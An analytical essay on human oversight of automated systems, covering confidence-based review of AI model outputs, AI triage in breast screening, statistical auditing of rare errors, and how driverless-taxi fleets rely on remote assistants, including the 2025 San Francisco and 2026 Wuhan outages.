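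Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with AUROC (−0.12). Some confidence scores were too coarse to be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different values, and the only policy that met the goal was to review everything. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best AUROC, 0.71, but needed people to review 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the equally accurate MiniMax M3, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold took it well past the goal. Overshooting doesn't explain why Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 exceeded the goal by more. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to people and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it narrowly missed the goal because its lower limit was 72.5%.

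Even the systems that qualified would let many errors through. The published figures imply that about 22% of the answers GPT-5.4 kept were wrong, and about 16% of Sonnet 5's. These errors are silent because the agents were confident enough that no one would have checked the answers. If a 99.9% reliable system had a confidence score no better than Qwen's, the earlier calculation suggests that people would have to review about 70% of its cases to catch 90% of its errors. It is unclear whether confidence scores get better or worse as systems become that reliable.

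### Triage in breast screening

The MASAI trial tested AI triage with real radiologists in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the national screening program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to one in which AI first scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read low- and intermediate-risk examinations, two read high-risk ones, and the AI also gave the radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.

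*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That works out at 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44% fall in reading workload that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports. The radiologists also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0.

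Those figures don't show how many cancers the radiologists missed. To learn that, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The AI procedure narrowly met the trial's standard of being no more than 20% worse.

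Screening's catch rate depends on both counts. With AI, screening found 6.4 of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, or 80.5%. Without AI, it found 73.8%, and the difference was statistically significant. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

This is the best evidence that AI triage can reduce human work without more errors escaping, but the trial's design limits what we can conclude from it. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI could remove only second readings, which are at most half of the total. The trial also can't separate the effect of triage from that of the decision support, which may have helped one reader do as well as two. Follow-up tests are work too, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists called back 2.2% for further tests with AI and 2.0% without.

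### Auditing the cases no one reviewed

The MASAI researchers could count missed cancers by waiting, because most eventually cause symptoms or show up at a later screening. A wrongly approved insurance claim may never be discovered unless someone looks for it.

Errors are easiest to count among the flagged cases, because people already review them, but the result is misleading. Suppose the system with 1,000 errors in a million cases flags 10,000 cases, of which 300 are wrong. The reviewers see an error rate of 3%, thirty times the true average, and learn nothing about the other 700 errors. If an update then makes the system confident about half of the errors it used to flag, the reviewers find 150 errors instead of 300. The AI seems to have improved, but the number of missed errors has risen from 700 to 850.

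A random audit avoids this by checking a random sample of the cases that no one reviewed and scaling up the result. In this example, before the update, 10,000 checks would turn up about seven errors, implying roughly 700 in all. Auditors can sample more heavily where they expect errors, provided they still sample everywhere and adjust for the different rates. If they check one in ten of the less confident answers and one in a thousand of the rest, each error found in the first group counts as ten and each error in the second as a thousand.

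When errors are very rare, the sample may contain none at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n checks in a row find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that fewer than 1 case in 10,000 is wrong, an auditor must check 30,000 cases and find no errors. At three minutes each, that takes 1,500 hours, or 300 days' work for one reviewer. Showing that the error rate is ten times lower takes ten times as long.

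In practice, an audit takes more than 30,000 checks. A single error in the sample raises the requirement to about 47,000. Auditors who catch only 80% of errors need 37,500 clean checks, and an employer can measure their catch rate by planting known errors. A system also has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass. If its true error rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than necessary, a sample of 30,000 will contain at least one error about a quarter of the time.

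But the sample size doesn't depend on how many cases the system handles. The same 30,000 checks are enough for a million cases a day or a billion, so a large operator can measure its errors with a tiny fraction of the work needed to catch them. The result holds only for the version of the system and the mix of cases in the sample. A company that releases a new model every month has to repeat the audit each time or have some reason to think the old one still applies.

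### Miles as checks

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organization RAND, applies this calculation to driverless cars, treating each mile as a check. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

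The other questions they considered take much longer to answer:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than people's (if no failures occur) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than people's (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

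The second row requires so many miles because an estimate that precise needs about 96 failures. The same arithmetic applies to an office audit, where measuring an error rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20% would take nearly a million checks.

Waymo's data through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the distance in the first row. If no one had died in a crash involving its cars over those miles, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate in 2013. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them. Larger improvements take fewer miles to show. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet that halved the death rate could demonstrate it in 1.1 billion miles, a tenth of the distance needed for a 20% improvement.

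The evidence on injuries is already strong. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures also imply that its cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small count, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, it is compatible with a true average of at most about eight.

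The human figures in this comparison are Waymo's estimates. They leave out freeways, and the figure for injury crashes includes an allowance for crashes that people don't report to the police. An outside comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes, by 81% over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, it found that their crash rate was 4% higher than people's, but the sample there was too small to support a firm conclusion.

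Kalra and Paddock's calculation considers only the miles driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher objects that no one would develop a car without taking many precautions first, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. Including that earlier confidence is more realistic, and it can reduce the number of miles needed, but only if the confidence was deserved. The researcher still thinks the miles-only calculation is worth doing, because companies continue to claim great safety on far too little evidence.

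Waymo's record also reflects the work of its remote staff. The cars could request human help on every mile counted, so no one can work out from the crash rate how many more errors would have been missed with fewer people on duty.

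## How many people stand behind a driverless fleet?

Much of what the public knows about the remote staff of driverless vehicles comes from companies' replies to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. In February 2026, he sent 14 questions to each of seven American companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The companies explained what the staff do and how they train them, and Waymo also said roughly how many are on duty.

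### From request to reply

The vehicle starts the exchange by requesting help. One of Aurora's driverless trucks might do so at an unusual road closure, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, explains in the company's letter that its cars request help when a situation is ambiguous, even if they could confidently carry on.

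Software then assigns the request to a person. Waymo's agents wait in a shared pool rather than watching particular cars, and each takes only the kinds of request for which they have passed a test. At Zoox, the agent sees and hears what the car's sensors pick up and sees the car's planned next move. Motional's staff can see outside the car but can't see or hear inside the cabin.

Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a Waymo cabin is clean or empty. For harder ones, the agent may suggest a path around an obstacle. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and the agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area.

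The car's software stays in control and decides what to do with the reply. In one video Waymo published, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to the pool. If advice isn't enough, Motional can send someone to the car. Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members are all senior agents working in the United States, handles collisions and deals with police and tow trucks.

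Remote driving, in which a person steers from a distance, is a different job. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but no one has used it outside training. As a last resort, Tesla lets its staff take over a car that is barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, so that nobody has to go out and fetch it.

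McNamara writes that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help themselves before an agent answers. In effect, Waymo has set a cautious confidence threshold, so a count of requests would overstate how often the cars need people.

### The published ratios

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, gave the fullest figures before it closed. In November 2023, a month after a serious collision that led Cruise to ground its cars, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff often had to step in. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, responded in a comment on the forum Hacker News, and a spokesperson added details. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports that each car was getting remote help 2–4% of the time, typically once every four to five miles, and that there was one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

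These figures are consistent. At an average speed of 10 miles an hour, they imply that a session lasted between half a minute and a little over a minute. A group of 15 to 20 cars would take up between 30% and 80% of one person's time, and the rest was a margin for random variation. Vogt thought the share of time cars spent getting help was already so low that cutting it further would save little money.

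The New York Times also counted 1.5 operations workers per Cruise car. This is consistent with one assistant per 15 to 20 cars, which counts seats rather than employees. If Cruise filled each seat around the clock with 4.2 employees, it would have needed only 0.21 to 0.28 assistants on the payroll per car, less than a fifth of the 1.5. Most of the operations staff must have been doing other work.

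On February 17, 2026, Waymo reported in its letter to Markey and in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week, those vehicles drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides.

The fleet has grown a lot since then. Waymo served six cities in February and 13 metropolitan areas by September. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) notes that the company does not disclose exact fleet sizes, but a Waymo recall in November covered 4,488 vehicles. McNamara expected staffing to change as the cars needed less help, so the February ratio may be out of date.

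In China, Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, told investors in 2025 that he was confident of reaching one remote assistant for every 30 vehicles by the end of the year. Peng, Lou and Wang (2025), in *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call*, define the ratio by how many vehicles an assistant can monitor, which may be more than an assistant usually covers. It is unclear whether the company reached that ratio. In March 2026, when the fleet had passed 1,400 vehicles, Peng, Lou and Wang (2026), in *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call*, said that remote assistance was becoming more efficient, but gave no ratio. By September 30 the fleet had reached 2,768, according to Pony AI Inc. (2026), in *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, its unaudited results for the quarter. At one assistant for every 30 vehicles, a fleet that size would need about 92 assistants on duty.

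| Operator or estimate | Date | Vehicles per remote worker | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | November 2023 | 15–20 | Driverless cars per assistant |
| Pony.ai | Target for end of 2025 | 30 | Vehicles one assistant can monitor |
| Waymo | February 2026 | 43 | Whole fleet divided by agents on duty |
| Goldman Sachs, for the industry | 2026 | 6 | Vehicles per remote operations worker |

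Wong's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* reports the Goldman Sachs estimate. It may look so different from the other estimates because it counts employees instead of seats. At 4.2 to 4.9 employees per seat, Waymo's 70 seats would require roughly 300 to 350 people, or about one employee for every nine vehicles.

The companies' shift patterns support multipliers of that size. Aurora's remote staff alternate between three and four 12-hour shifts a week. That averages 42 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes exactly four people, before allowing for leave. May Mobility gives its staff 80 minutes of breaks in a working day of eight and a quarter hours, so they are available for about 84% of it.

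Tesla told Markey that its remote staff work in Austin and Palo Alto, but not how many there are. Zoox gave no headcount either, but said that it tracks staff workload in real time and, when staff are busy, will call in more people, move requests to another center or take robotaxis out of service. An operator that can take cars out of service can always keep its ratio of cars to assistants within bounds, so the ratio may reflect how many assistants it could hire rather than how reliable its cars are.

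### What 70 agents can cover

By Waymo's figures, its fleet drives four million miles a week. That is about 23,800 miles of driving every hour, or 340 for each of the 70 agents. If all 3,000 cars were on the road at once, the agents could give each one at most 70 × 60 ÷ 3,000 = 1.4 minutes of attention per hour.

The cars are never all out at once, though. Four million miles spread over the whole week is only eight miles per hour for each car. If a taxi averages 20 miles an hour in service, then about 1,200 are typically on the road, and the limit on help rises to 3.5 minutes per hour for each of them. Cruise said its cars used between 1.2 and 2.4 minutes per hour in 2023. So although Waymo has more than twice as many cars per assistant as Cruise had, the published numbers don't show that its cars get less help for each hour on the road.

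They do show that nobody is driving the cars remotely, since 70 people can't steer 1,200 taxis. Human Progress makes this point, but also takes the figure as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. That doesn't follow, because a short request takes so little of an agent's time. The table shows how far the fleet would drive for each request that an agent deals with, depending on how long requests take and how busy the agents are:

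| Agent's time per request | Agents busy 80% of the time | Agents busy 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.2 miles | 4.7 miles |
| 30 seconds | 3.5 miles | 14 miles |
| 2 minutes | 14 miles | 57 miles |

Every entry is compatible with what Waymo has published, though the bottom row is less likely because Waymo describes exchanges that last seconds. Even the middle column is realistic, since by the square-root rule a single pool of 70 people could be busy 80% of the time and still answer more than 95% of requests without a wait. But Waymo may keep many agents idle as a reserve for events such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Agents also spend some of their time on dirty cabins and tow trucks, which have little to do with how well the car drives.

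Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote sessions happen, per mile or per trip. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the rate a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and argued that a raw count doesn't matter much because the cars resolve most requests alone. May Mobility objected that companies have no standard way of counting sessions, so comparisons could mislead.

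This argument has some merit, because a car that requests help too early will look worse on such a measure than one that drives into wet concrete without requesting help. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions ended with a person changing the car's plan, and that figure would have resolved most of the problem. Without either number, outsiders know little more than Goodall did in 2020, when he had to estimate requests for help from disengagement rates.

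### Fewer obstacles, more passengers

The companies are more willing to say whether the rate is rising or falling. McNamara writes that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now.

A change in shares puts some limits on the change in the total but doesn't determine it. For every 100 requests in 2022, 90 were for obstacles and 10 were of other kinds. If the other kinds stayed as common, obstacle requests must have fallen from 90 to about 0.6 to make up 6% of the new total. The total would then have fallen from 100 to 10.6, which is almost a full nine. If the other kinds became more common, perhaps because Motional tried harder routes, the total fell by less.

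Pony.ai's staff describe a similar change. Sun Jian, who joined as an in-car safety operator in 2021, told Wong that a car then might need five or six takeovers a day. Later, robotaxis would stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for remote staff to guide them, but now they usually drive around it.

The staff still have work because they also look after passengers. One operator spends much of her day reminding people to fasten seat belts and close doors properly. Another calls riders about earphones they left behind. First-time riders press the help button to ask where to put their luggage, and one angry caller turned out to have been frightened by an ordinary U-turn.

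This affects the staffing formula because requests about the road depend on miles and software quality, while requests from passengers depend mostly on the number of rides. If a company cuts road requests tenfold and passenger requests stay the same, its total workload falls by much less than tenfold. Better design can prevent some passenger requests, as Pony.ai did for some blind riders by adding accessibility features. But the service will keep getting nervous first-time passengers for as long as it is expanding.

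### When the advice is slow or wrong

Markey asked several questions about quality, including one about latency, the time information takes to travel between the car and the remote worker. May Mobility's typical one-way delay is 100 to 140 milliseconds and Nuro's is 200. Waymo's is 150 for its American centers and 250 for those abroad. At Motional, information takes 300 milliseconds to reach the remote worker and 80 to get back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

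Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no one has established a limit for remote assistance. That limit is probably much higher. Most of the delay that matters comes from the person responding. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about four feet in the tenth of a second that separates Waymo's foreign and domestic centers, and it could travel another 180 feet if the agent then takes five seconds to look at the scene and reply. A lost connection is more serious, and the companies say their vehicles are designed to find a safe place to stop if that happens.

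About half of Waymo's remote agents work in two cities in the Philippines, which raises the question of whether they know American traffic rules. They need a Philippine driver's license, not an American one, and Markey's office found no other company with such a policy. The concern is shared by both parties. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, has also raised concerns about the overseas staff.

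Waymo replies that it trains these agents on local American road rules, requires good English and clean driving records, and gives the most complex tasks only to staff in the United States. A license exam is a fairly weak test of whether someone can understand a confusing scene on a screen, so Waymo's own tests could well be better. The company measures how often each agent is right. Those results would be far more informative than whether an agent has a license, but Waymo hasn't published them for its American and Philippine centers.

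The companies respond to worries about bad advice mainly by saying that the vehicle can refuse it. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis wouldn't act on guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk, and the others gave similar assurances. Markey's office contrasts these assurances with a case that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described in March 2026. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

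A driverless car's ability to reject a remote agent's advice protects people well against suggestions that would make the car hit something, but poorly against mistaken answers about what a signal or sign means. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in the way, the car's own sensors can show that the path is unsafe. When the car's software can't interpret something and refers the question to a person, the car has no independent way to tell that the answer is wrong. A remote assistant exposed this weakness by telling a Waymo car in San Francisco that a red light was green.

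Even a low error rate can produce many wrong answers. Suppose Waymo's agents answer one request every 14 miles, as in two of the entries in the table above. Over four million miles a week, they would give about 286,000 answers. If they were right 99.9% of the time, almost 290 of those would be wrong. Most of the wrong answers would presumably do no harm, and the cars would reject some of the rest. But people are less than 99.9% accurate at many tasks. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. That seems right, because even if a car flags every difficult case, its safety depends on the replies it gets.

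Companies use training and audits to try to keep the replies good. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, and the agent has to retrain before returning to live work. All its agents recertify every six months. Tesla audits a random sample of help requests and takes staff off duty for coaching if they chose the wrong action. Waymo's supervisors judge agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives agents a reason to hurry.

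Training also limits how quickly a company can add people. Motional's program takes about 60 days. Recruits at Pony.ai train for about a month and then typically work for six months supervised one-on-one by an experienced operator. Pony.ai's fleet roughly doubled between March and September 2026. Unless its cars needed help half as often by the end of that period, it must have had many beginners, each taking up some of an experienced operator's time.

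### Everyone else on the payroll

Remote assistants are a small part of the workforce. McNamara's letter lists the others who keep Waymo's cars running: mechanics, electricians for the charging equipment, people who prepare cars for passengers, security guards, facilities managers, and professional drivers who test the technology. In KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company’s path in autonomous driving*, Peng mentions ground support and logistics staff at Pony.ai. He expects no significant rise in staff per vehicle as the fleet expands.

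Many of these people do work that a taxi driver used to do between fares. When a passenger is sick on the back seat, a taxi driver notices and cleans it up. In a driverless taxi, a remote agent may have to check the cabin, and a depot worker has to clean it. Workers have found worse things than human feces in the back of a Waymo, according to *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), an interview with one of them.

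*Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) compared the jobs in traditional and automated taxi services and concluded that automation had transformed the operator's role rather than eliminated it. Leah Kaplan, a systems engineer at George Washington University, later said in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that the driver's work splits into remote operation, customer support, fleet maintenance and incident coordination.

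Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and John Helveston built a cost model of taxi and robotaxi services using archival research, interviews and direct observation. GW Engineering's *Rethinking the Road* (2024) reports their main finding on employment, that a switch to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, leaving 24 to 43 for every 100 today. The researchers also expect the new jobs to pay higher wages, so labor would still be a large part of the cost.

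Counting only remote assistants would suggest a much bigger drop. Waymo's 70 agents cover a fleet that would need about 1,200 drivers at a typical moment, a reduction of 94%. If Kaplan's range applied to Waymo, the company would have roughly 290 to 510 frontline workers on duty for those 1,200 taxis, and remote agents would be between a seventh and a quarter of them. This is only a rough check, since Kaplan's team was modeling an earlier and less mature industry. But that share is close to the estimate for Cruise, where remote assistants were less than a fifth of the operations staff.

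Fortune (2026) gives a much lower figure of about 190 workers to manufacture and service every 1,000 driverless cars created and deployed each year. That is about an eighth of Cruise's 1.5 workers per car, even though it includes manufacturing. Cruise was running a small fleet that was still under development, so some of its staff could have supported many more cars. The two figures also cover different jobs, so the gap between them does not show progress.

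The distinction between these jobs matters more for oversight than the total number of workers. Better driving software reduces the work of remote assistants and of the crews who recover stranded cars. Cleaning, charging and tire changes still increase with miles and rides, however few errors the cars make.

### Rules on remote staff

Markey's office concluded that the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. At the end of March 2026, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to investigate the companies' practices. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, he was also working on a bill to regulate the use of remote assistants. NHTSA already has some influence in individual cases. For example, Zoox operates under a federal exemption that expressly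 permits its remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements.

California's motor vehicle regulations also cover the training of remote staff, and Zoox says its program conforms to them. Nuro says the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. The other standards are voluntary. An industry consortium published a best-practice document in 2023 that separates remote assistance from remote driving and gives guidance on training. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit it against that document in 2025. As the companies describe them, these American rules and standards cover who may do the work and how to prepare them, but not how many must be on duty.

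In China, by contrast, the transport ministry's 2023 guideline called for at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. Human Progress attributes the ratio to concern about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, and notes that the requirement has since loosened. Pony.ai's target of one operator for every 30 taxis also suggests this, since it would not meet the 2023 minimum.

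A fixed ratio of staff to cars is simple to enforce, but it doesn't let staffing fall as the cars become more reliable. At one person for every three cars, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, and making the cars ten times more reliable would not have reduced that number. A looser ratio, such as one person for every 30 cars, might provide more than enough people for a fleet of 3,000 but leave cars waiting in a fleet of 60, because small teams need proportionally more spare capacity.

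Regulators could instead limit how long a vehicle waits for a reply when it requests help. That would let companies reduce staff as their cars improved, while small fleets would still have to keep enough people on duty. It would also reward companies for making their cars request help less often, whether or not the cars needed less help, so regulators would have to track the mistakes that cars make without requesting help.

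## What happens when many vehicles need help at once?

An operator could meet a limit on waiting times easily on most days and still miss it badly on a few. The square-root rule provides a margin for requests that bunch up by chance. That margin is far too small when a blackout, a storm or a failed server causes many requests at once.

Driverless fleets are especially prone to having many vehicles need help at once. Human drivers who come to a dark traffic light react in different ways, and none of them has to ask for help before crossing. When cars run the same software with the same confidence threshold, a scene that makes one request help will probably make the next one do so too. Cars in one city also share its weather, power supply and phone network, and an operator's whole fleet may depend on the same servers.

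Even a weak link between cars upsets the staffing arithmetic. Suppose each of N cars spends a share p of its time getting help, and the correlation between any two cars is r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always need help together. The variance of the number needing help at once is

Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

For the earlier example of 1,000 machines that each need a minute of help every two hours, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 2.9 to 9.5. For 10,000 machines, the standard deviation rises from 9.1 to 91. With this slight correlation, a tenfold larger fleet needs almost ten times the margin, compared with about three times if requests were independent.

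### A thousand requests in ten minutes

Suppose those 1,000 machines are cars, and all of them request help within the same ten minutes. At one minute per case, that is 1,000 minutes of work. The team of 13, which normally handles about 8 cases at a time, would take 77 minutes to finish.

| People on duty | Time from first request to empty queue | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 77 minutes | 67 minutes |
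| 26 | 38 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 67 | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 10 minutes | almost none |

Clearing the queue within five minutes of the last request therefore takes 67 people. If all the requests came at the same moment, clearing them in five minutes would take 200 people.

The 77-minute estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that each car needs help only once. If the cars go back to making ordinary requests, the 13 people need about two hours to catch up. They may never catch up if the cause persists. Suppose each car drives for ten minutes, reaches another dark signal and needs another minute of help. The fan-out is then 11, so 13 people can support 143 cars. The other 857 will be waiting at any given time until the power comes back or the operator takes cars off the road.

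### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals were dark by noon, and that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and it waits for a reply. These requests caused no notable trouble for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m. their number rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waiting at dark intersections added to the congestion. Waymo had been returning cars to the depot since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended the service and stepped up efforts to park or recall the cars.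 It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo hasn't explained why the surge came five hours after the first signals went dark. The sun set just before 5 p.m., and darkness and heavier traffic may have made the intersections harder for the cars to interpret, but that is a guess.

Most crossings went well. Waymo's account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on, and people had to fetch the car in the rest. (The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA, describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, nearly two for each of the 829 cars.) Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. At a city hearing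 in March 2026, it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed the roads, so the public can't tell how many of the stops lasted much longer than two minutes.

SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff in one case spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching a Waymo representative. A passenger quoted by Transport Topics gave up on customer support after about three minutes, got out and walked.

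### Was it a shortage of people?

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's account of surging requests and slow replies supports his view.

A simple shortage of staff fits the published numbers less well. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a one-minute confirmation, the work would have kept about 20 people busy over the six hours before the suspension. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide two months later. Even if half of the crossings had happened in the final 55 minutes, they would have needed about 64 people. Waymo says its cars request confirmation only occasionally, so the actual workload from successful crossings was presumably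 much smaller. The agents also had to look after the rest of the fleet, but something else probably slowed them down.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests several possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The wireless network may have failed, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage did knock out cellular networks. Agents may have sent advice that the cars rejected. Smith also thinks companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays grow well beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

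That could happen at an intersection, where an agent who clears the third car in a line achieves nothing until someone clears the first. If a gap in traffic closes before the reply arrives, the car may need to send another request, and the time spent on the first one is wasted. Handling requests in the order they arrive, as the Erlang C formula assumes, would then be a bad policy. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a system for prioritizing problems. It wouldn't say how many remote operators it had for its fleet, or when it would have more capacity.

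### Asking less often

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, and cars there use that information to cross dark intersections "more decisively". Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

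This removes work from the queue by letting the cars make more decisions that no person has reviewed. That can still be the right choice, because each review causes much more delay during a surge. On a quiet evening, a review takes a minute of an agent's time and holds up one car. With 13 agents and 500 cars waiting, the same review delays every car in the queue by a thirteenth of a minute, for a total of 38 minutes of blocked road. Under Chow's rule, a review worth making on an ordinary day may not be worth making during a surge.

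The amount of safety lost through the remedy depends on what the cars were unsure about. If a car can't tell whether a signal is dark or its cameras have failed to see the light, knowing that the whole district has no power is mostly enough to decide, and a person would add little. But Waymo says agents also verify that it is safe to proceed, and a car can't use a blackout map to see whether a pedestrian is about to step out or a police officer is waving the cross traffic through. Those situations are more common in a blackout, so Waymo may have eliminated some of the requests where people were most useful.

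Waymo could largely settle this by publishing how often its agents told a car not to cross. If they almost never did, the confirmations mainly caused delay. If they said no once in 200 requests, dropping 1,000 confirmations would allow about five crossings that a person would have stopped, and some of those might end in a crash.

### Wuhan, Beijing and the California freeways

On the evening of March 31, 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless-taxi service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a system failure, and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Nobody was reported injured, though other vehicles hit some of the stopped cars.

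The most likely cause of the Wuhan outage is a lost connection. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thinks a breakdown in communication with Baidu's systems is more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article published a hundred days after the outage, states as fact that lost contact with the cloud triggered a safety routine that stopped the cars where they were. But according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had still not published the cause when the service partly restarted in August. Cruise's cars had similar trouble in San Francisco in 2022. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive* describes at least four episodes in which they lost contact with company servers, including one on June 28 that involved nearly 60 vehicles.

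If the connection failed, no number of remote assistants could have guided the cars. But there may also have been too few customer service staff and road crews. One Wuhan passenger couldn't reach customer service and spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes. Another got through about 15 seconds after pressing the emergency button. The car's screen showed that workers would arrive within five minutes, but they hadn't come after ten. A company that can usually get a crew to one stranded car in five minutes can't reach a hundred cars that quickly if they all stop at once.

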